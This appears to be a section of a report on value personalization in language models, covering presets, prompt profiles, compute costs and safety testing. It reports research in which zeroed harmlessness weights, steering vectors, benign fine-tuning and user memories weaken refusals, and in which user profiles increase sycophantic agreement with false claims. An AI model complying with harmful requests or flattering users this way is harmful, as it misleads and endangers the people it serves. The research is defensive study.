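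### Clusters, presets and languages

Grouping users lets a provider serve rare preferences with little data. Xie and colleagues explain that most people give too little feedback for a system to learn from them individually, so it helps to pool users with similar tastes. But the groups tend to form around common preferences.

Suppose that, of 100 users, sixty want a bluntness level of 0.3, thirty-five want 0.5 and five want 0.9. The provider can offer only two presets and places them to minimize the total squared distance between what people want and what they get. The best positions are 0.30 and 0.55. The sixty get what they want, the thirty-five get a preset 0.05 too high, and the five get one 0.35 too low. Moving a preset to 0.9 would suit the five but increase the total, because the other 95 would have to share a preset at 0.37.

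Coarse steps have a milder version of this effect. On a slider with steps of 0.25, a user who wants 10 percent of the weight on tradition gets zero. This hurts anyone with a small but firm commitment, however common that commitment is. Finer steps fix the problem and add almost no compute if the weights are in the prompt, but with fully merged models every extra step requires another copy of the model.

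A system can include many values but rarely select some of them. VISPA's 31 values include ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity, but the classifier ranked it among the top six for only 0.7 percent of inputs in the Overton tests, compared with 66 percent for harmfulness. Ubuntu's low rate might be correct for the English-language dilemmas in the test, or the classifier might not recognize when ubuntu is relevant. We can't tell which from the selection rates alone.

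With Modular Pluralism, adding a community requires more computation at inference as well as in training. Its default community models improved the match with survey answers most for the United States and least for Nigeria. Adding a model trained on African cultural texts reduced the remaining distance from survey answers for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7 percent. But in Overton mode, each new community adds another comment to every answer, including answers for people with no connection to that community.

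The same preference can take more GPU time in some languages than in others. A sentence in Hindi often needs more tokens than the same sentence in English. If a language uses twice as many, a 500-token profile becomes 1,000 tokens and a 300-token answer becomes 600. On the common workload, the profile then adds about 40 milliseconds of GPU time instead of 14. The time nearly triples because the chip rereads twice as much cache for each of twice as many tokens. Numerical weights, steering vectors and adapters avoid most of this increase, since their size doesn't depend on the user's language.

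A user could write in English to save tokens, but that might change the values in the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models leaned less toward secular values and self-expression in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some models shifted toward tradition and security in Hindi.

### Is a prompt enough?

There is a good case that cheap prompts already provide most of the pluralism people need. One sentence asking for diverse values quadrupled the share of answer sets that included traditional values. A written profile costs a few dollars per million answers, needs no minimum number of users and can express values that no preset option covers. By comparison, training a separate model or adapter for each outlook looks like an expensive way to draw out values the model can already express.

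A prompt may change a model's wording without changing its trained defaults. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer two Llama models toward particular values by putting ten example answers in the prompt. This failed when the examples came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, and worked better when they came from sets written to express diverse values. Examples that all resemble the default give the model nothing else to copy. Mahbub and colleagues had more success with examples, probably because theirs were survey answers, which already differ clearly from one another.

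Models can also give the same answers for different reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed an organization's decision policy or only reproduced its decisions. In one field, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well they followed the policy. A model prompted with a cautious user's profile might likewise give the expected answer about medication but revert to its defaults on questions the profile doesn't mention.

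Some of those defaults come from the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The distance between Gemma-7B's answers and the distribution of Japanese survey answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the distance for American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The tests used early models and multiple-choice questions, but the distance rose for nearly every pair of models tested.

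Neither side has run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to give a model a traditional or cautious profile, ask it about subjects the profile never mentions, and see whether the values carry over. Until someone does, prompts seem adequate for people who can say what they want about the subject at hand, but they don't help people who don't write one.

### The case against more choice

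More choice could also make people worse off. If a model always argues from the user's own values, the user may hear fewer good objections. OpenAI raised this problem when it warned about AIs that amplify existing beliefs. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to the preferences a model should learn from. People may want something that harms them, such as a chatbot that acts human, or something that conflicts with other people's interests.

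Letting users choose their own tradeoffs can also remove a shared starting point. If the elderly driver's son and daughter both ask about him, and the son has put safety first and the daughter independence, each arrives at the family discussion with a well-written case for their own side. An Overton answer would give both the same list of considerations to argue about. Public debates about taxes or vaccines could lose their shared starting point in the same way, on a much larger scale.

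A provider could avoid this by letting users choose the tone everywhere while still presenting several views on contested public questions. That wouldn't take much more compute, because a longer answer that covers both sides uses about as much GPU time as a written profile. It's unclear how large the echo-chamber effect would be. PRISM and Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from 233,000 comparisons, record what people prefer in short conversations, so they can't show whether a year of agreeable answers would change anyone's opinions.

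Some people will probably use the settings more than others. Writing a good profile takes time, some knowledge of the product and the ability to put one's values into words. Methods that learn from a user's history remove that work, but the tests of private adapters on the most active reviewers suggest that these methods suit heavy users best. A person who uses a chatbot twice a month will probably get the default with either approach.

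A better default would help that person more than another menu would. The people in Zhang and colleagues' survey were spread around a balanced average and the models weren't, so a provider could move the default closer to that average. The provider would pay for the training once, and each answer would cost no more than before unless the answers became longer. People far from the average would still need a way to ask for something else.

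## Consequences for safety

Many research systems treat harmlessness as an adjustable weight, so a user could turn it down to zero. Lin and colleagues tested PARM, their single guide model, on requests designed to probe safety. In one example, a user asked for help with a financial crime. With no weight on harmlessness, the model explained how to commit it. With the weight split evenly, it recommended honest paperwork and legal advice. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused and suggested lawful ways to save money.

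The numbers on such a scale don't correspond to fixed levels of safety. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used their own training method and two rival methods to train separate models at five weights, from 20 to 80 percent on helpfulness. At 80 percent helpfulness, an AI judge instructed to put harmlessness first preferred the answers of models trained with their method in 53 to 77 percent of comparisons. A setting of "20 percent harmlessness" can therefore produce different behaviour in two models trained at that weight. Chen and colleagues released only the models they found safe in their own tests.

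Researchers need both ends of the scale to measure a tradeoff. A provider doesn't have to offer both ends to its users.

### Choices within the limits and choices about them

The hunter who wants a list of animals is asking for a different balance within what a provider already allows, while someone who wants help with a crime is asking the provider to allow something new. A weighted sum handles both requests the same way, because enough helpfulness can always make up for some harm. The 23 percent chance of a refusal in the worked example for the combined objective might suit a question about hunting, but the formula would give the same figure for a request to plan a robbery with the same scores.

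A constraint separates the two cases. Let H_j be the share of answers that break rule j, and ε_j the highest share the provider will accept. For each preference vector α, the provider looks for a model π_α that solves

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\alpha_i r_i(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\alpha\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad H_j(\pi_\alpha)\le\varepsilon_j\ \text{for every } j$$

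The user's weights appear in the objective but not in the limits, so no choice of weights can raise any limit ε_j. Ordinary caution can remain one of the aims that users adjust. Each kind of serious harm needs its own limit, because a model could do well on hate speech and badly on self-harm and still meet a limit on the average.

Some systems let people adjust the limits themselves. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) generates adapters for whichever safety policies someone selects. Switching a policy off in a model with 1.5 billion parameters reduced the share of safe answers in that category, though in some categories, such as violence, the model stayed safe because its original training had taught it to refuse. *Palette* (2026) loosens refusals in authorized areas and aims to keep them everywhere else. A poison control centre might have a good reason to want this. In the formula, the provider would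 raise one ε_j for that customer and leave the others unchanged. The provider would need to make that decision based on who the customer is, rather than offer a slider.

Training enforces a constraint only approximately, so a provider also needs safeguards that don't depend on the user's settings. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of assistants with memory, argues for keeping the constraint where users can't revise it. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends conservative defaults when the evidence about a user is weak. A provider that infers preferences from a user's history should therefore not infer that the user wants looser limits.

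Some evidence also supports scoring safety separately. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Of the safety-related items that at least one of the single-aim models judged correctly, the combined model also got an average of 62 percent right. The figure was 87 percent for refusing offensive requests but only 43 percent for refusing dangerous ones. This is a harsh measure, because two models with opposite habits will get most items right between them. Still, a provider shouldn't assume that one combined score will preserve the finer safety judgements.

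### What a provider has to test

Each method of customization changes a different part of the system, so each needs different tests.

| Method | What varies between users | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile | Text, with no limit on variety | One model with many kinds of profile, in short and long conversations |
| Menu or weights in the prompt | A known set of inputs | Every preset, or a sample of the weights |
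| Private adapters | The model's weights | Every adapter, again after each retraining |
| Shared or merged adapters | The mixture of weights | Each adapter alone and a sample of blends |
| Guided decoding | Token probabilities | Each guide across its range of strengths |
| Activation steering | The model's internal state | Both directions, several strengths, and aims the user didn't change |
| Output mixing | The share of each model's predictions | Each model alone and a sample of mixtures |

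Prompts keep the weights fixed, which lets a provider study one model in depth, but nobody can list every profile that users might write. With adapters and merges, the provider knows exactly which models it is serving, but testing one reveals little about another. With guides and steering vectors, behaviour changes continuously with the strength, so a model that passes a test at one strength may fail it at a higher one. Pan and colleagues point out that earlier steering studies measured only the value they meant to change, which would miss a loss of caution caused by steering a different value.

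Suppose a provider tests every variant with 400 harmful requests, the number in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. Generating the answers would cost very little on the common workload. The table is also based on people reviewing 1 percent of the answers, at a minute each.

| What the provider offers | Variants | Test answers | Chip rent | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One default | 1 | 400 | 0.3 cents | 4 minutes |
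| Three aims in steps of 0.1 | 66 | 26,400 | 19 cents | 4.4 hours |
| Five aims | 1,001 | 400,400 | 2.90 dollars | 67 hours |
| Ten aims | 92,378 | 37 million | 265 dollars | 6,200 hours |
| A million private adapters | 1,000,000 | 400 million | 2,900 dollars | 67,000 hours |

An AI judge would add to the cost of renting chips, and adversarial testing takes many attempts per request. Even so, the chip time for a basic test is affordable in every row of the table, and human attention would run out much sooner. The test takes about 5 seconds of chip time per private adapter, less than the fastest OPPU training run.

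More variants also mean more false alarms. If a safe variant has a 1 percent chance of failing the test by bad luck, the chance that at least one of 66 safe variants fails is 48 percent. Even a variant that gives 400 safe answers out of 400 could still have a true failure rate of about 0.7 percent.

### Sampling the settings

A provider can test a sample of settings instead of all of them. If 5 percent of the settings are unsafe, a random sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether the menu has a thousand settings or a million. If only one in a thousand is unsafe, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000.

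Lin and colleagues chose settings more deliberately when they evaluated PARM with three aims. Of the 66 settings in steps of 0.1, they tested all 30 in which at least one aim had no weight, but only 6 of the 36 that mixed all three. This covers the extremes well, but it is not enough for safety because the worst behaviour is not always at an extreme. In the LambdaMix example about marketing, the even split had the lowest harmlessness score of the three settings.

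*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives some support for testing fewer points along a merge. It measured the safety of two assistants, each merged with its base model at ratios from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's own score. Scores for hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. A provider could start with widely spaced settings, add more where the results change quickly, and test the most used settings more thoroughly.

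### Harmless aims can weaken refusals

Testing matters because even harmless customization can make a model less safe. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken its refusals (summarized in Xiong, He and colleagues, *Steering Externalities*, 2026). *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that process sound. Training three of these models on harmless recordings raised the share of harmful requests they complied with from under 10 percent to as much as 87 percent. The highest figure came from a filtered selection of recordings, so typical training data may do less damage. After training, the models could still detect harmful requests but refused fewer of them.

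One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews this idea and several others, including that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights. If either is right, refusals are easy to disturb by accident, and training a private adapter on a user's ordinary film reviews could do it.

*CSULoRA* (2026) corrects an adapter after training. It compares a model before and after safety training to estimate which changes matter for safety, then shrinks the parts of the adapter that overlap with them. The correction greatly reduced harmful compliance, kept most of what the adapter had learned, and added no overhead at inference. However, the estimate may miss some safety changes or include unrelated ones, so a provider would still have to test the corrected adapter.

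Merging can make models more or less safe. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merges of a model trained to refuse with one trained to classify text. The merged models still refused but lost most of the classification ability, because refusal training had changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as classification training had. Merging two models in equal proportions can therefore give one much more influence than the other. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that merging can also restore safety lost in fine-tuning. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) criticizes earlier work on safe merging for relying on fixed tests and a narrow range of models or skills, so claims that a merging method is safe need support from more varied tests.

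Personal memories can weaken a model's refusals without changing its weights. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five memory systems to give five models harmless facts about users, such as hobbies and routines. They compared the models' answers to harmful requests with and without these memories. With memories, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 14.5 percent to between 24.5 and 29.3 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 9 percent to between 21 and 31 percent. In one case, memories of hiking trips led a model to treat a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

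The effect was strongest when the memories and the request were about the same subject. The memory system that stored more abstract facts did the least damage in four of the five models. Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a step that checks whether personal details are making a harmful request look acceptable.

### Steering and its side effects

Steering vectors offer the clearest evidence that a harmless setting can affect safety. Xiong and colleagues steered three models toward JSON, a structured data format. On Llama-2-7B, the share of valid JSON answers rose from 61 to 74 percent, but attempts to elicit harmful answers also succeeded more often on the steered models. This is probably because steering makes the models less likely to refuse in their first few words, which shape the rest of the answer. A guide that favours blunt or brief openings might have the same effect,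 which is a good reason to test guides on harmful requests as well as on essays.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested steering for many traits on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The largest changes came with adversarially worded requests. With plain requests, the change was usually under 15 points.

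A trait's name was a poor guide to its effect. For example, steering toward coordinating with other AI systems made models refuse more. The overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction (the average difference between its internal states on harmful and harmless requests) was a better predictor. For one type of adversarial request, this overlap explained at least 85 percent of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. A provider could calculate the overlap before generating any answers and test the most worrying vectors first.

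Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that removing that overlap helped only a little. They instead searched for the part of each vector that most weakened refusals, requiring that the intended effect stay about the same and that the model not refuse more harmless requests. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across three traits and seven kinds of test.

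| Model | Not steered | Steered | Refusal overlap removed | Harmful part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors had 88 to 113 percent of the original effect, and the correction adds no computation when the model runs. It also worked against three kinds of adversarial request that Li and Kasneci hadn't used to find it. Refusals of borderline but harmless questions rose by at most about 4 points compared with ordinary steering.

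When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints in a test on Llama, harmful answers almost vanished, but wrongful refusals rose by 50 points. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead avoids this problem by learning to push the model toward refusal on harmful requests while leaving it almost unchanged on harmless ones.

These results are encouraging for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. But the main tests used traits such as self-awareness and power-seeking, and a vector for bluntness or caution might be harder to separate from refusal.

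### The cost of one filter for every variant

A provider can also check every answer with a separate filter, whichever settings produced it. On the common workload, a 1-billion-parameter classifier that reads the 200-token question and 300-token answer would take about 1 millisecond of GPU time, or 56 cents per million answers. Reading a 500-token profile too would double both figures. Without the profile, an 8-billion-parameter filter would take 8 milliseconds and cost about $4.50 per million answers. These figures are calculated for an ideal chip, but the added time is small compared with that of ALIGNBEAM, which made answers take roughly five times as long.

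The wait may bother users more than the expense does. If the filter has to approve the whole answer before the user sees any of it, the wait is about 2.5 seconds. Approving 50 tokens at a time would cut the wait to about 0.4 seconds, but the user might then read the start of an answer that the filter later stops.

The filter's cost doesn't grow with the number of settings, and the provider can improve it once for everybody. But the filter doesn't make the variants equally safe. If it catches 95 percent of harmful answers, a variant that produces them for 1 percent of risky requests would still get 5 past the filter for every 10,000 such requests, and a variant that produces them for 10 percent would get 50 past it. A filter that only blocks answers also can't help a user whose setting makes the model refuse too much.

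### Flattery and over-agreement

Some harm from personalization would pass any filter for dangerous content. For example, a model that knows what a user believes may agree with them when it should correct them. *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes between agreeing with false facts, confirming memories the system never stored, and going along with exaggerated value claims.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how personalization affects inappropriate agreement, using 3,298 messages in which an invented user makes a doubtful claim. Supporting a reasonable view didn't count against a model. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little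 difference, so the extra text wasn't the cause.

The profile had the most effect when it came directly before the question. Its effect fell to 3.9 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and maths separated the two. Moving the profile further from the question may conflict with prefix caching, which works best when the profile comes after the shared instructions. Nobody seems to have tested whether putting a profile before a few thousand tokens of instructions would reduce flattery enough to justify losing the shared cache.

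Data from real users shows a similar but less uniform effect. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and had models give personal advice with and without that context. A memory profile increased over-agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1, so remembering a user doesn't necessarily increase over-agreement.

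A tone setting can have the same effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and found that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also 40 percent more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to a summary by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026). OpenAI says that changing ChatGPT's personality does not change its safety rules, but a model can follow every safety rule and still tell a worried user that a mistaken belief about their medication is correct. The models in the study were made warmer through training, whereas ChatGPT's warmth setting probably works through the prompt, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

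How a provider defines a value also affects safety. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values they thought likely to encourage flattery and had an AI model write scoring rules for them. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views and penalized answers that challenged them. Training a small model to favour the 20 values, instead of their opposites, raised inappropriate agreement by 3 points on average and by 6 for supportiveness. A provider could write better rules, such as ones that reward kind corrections.

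### The case for allowing more choice

A single default also has safety problems, because its mistakes affect every user. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. A choice of value tradeoffs might have let some users avoid that behaviour.

Separate variants spread this risk but don't necessarily reduce it. Suppose every trained model has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw. A single default then has a 5 percent chance of affecting all users. With ten independent, equally popular variants, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 40 percent, but each flawed variant reaches only a tenth of the users. The expected number of people affected is the same. In practice, the variants share a base model and many of its flaws, and a problem that affects few people may take longer to notice.

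Another argument for allowing customization is that refusing it sends people to open models with fewer safeguards. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* makes the related point that merging an open assistant with its already public base model adds no new risk. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company whose weights are private, since its model may be able to do harmful things that no open model can.

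For ordinary requests, whether withholding a looser setting reduces harm depends on how many people would leave. Suppose a provider's default gives 1 harmful answer per 1,000 requests, a looser setting would give 2, and an open alternative gives 20. Withholding the looser setting increases total harm if more than about 5 percent of the people who want it switch to the open model. If the open model gives only 5 harmful answers per 1,000, the threshold is 25 percent. These rates are invented, and there doesn't seem to be any public data on how many users switch after a refusal. A provider could run a randomized trial of a caution setting and record how many people in each group stop using the service, but it would still have to ask them where they went.
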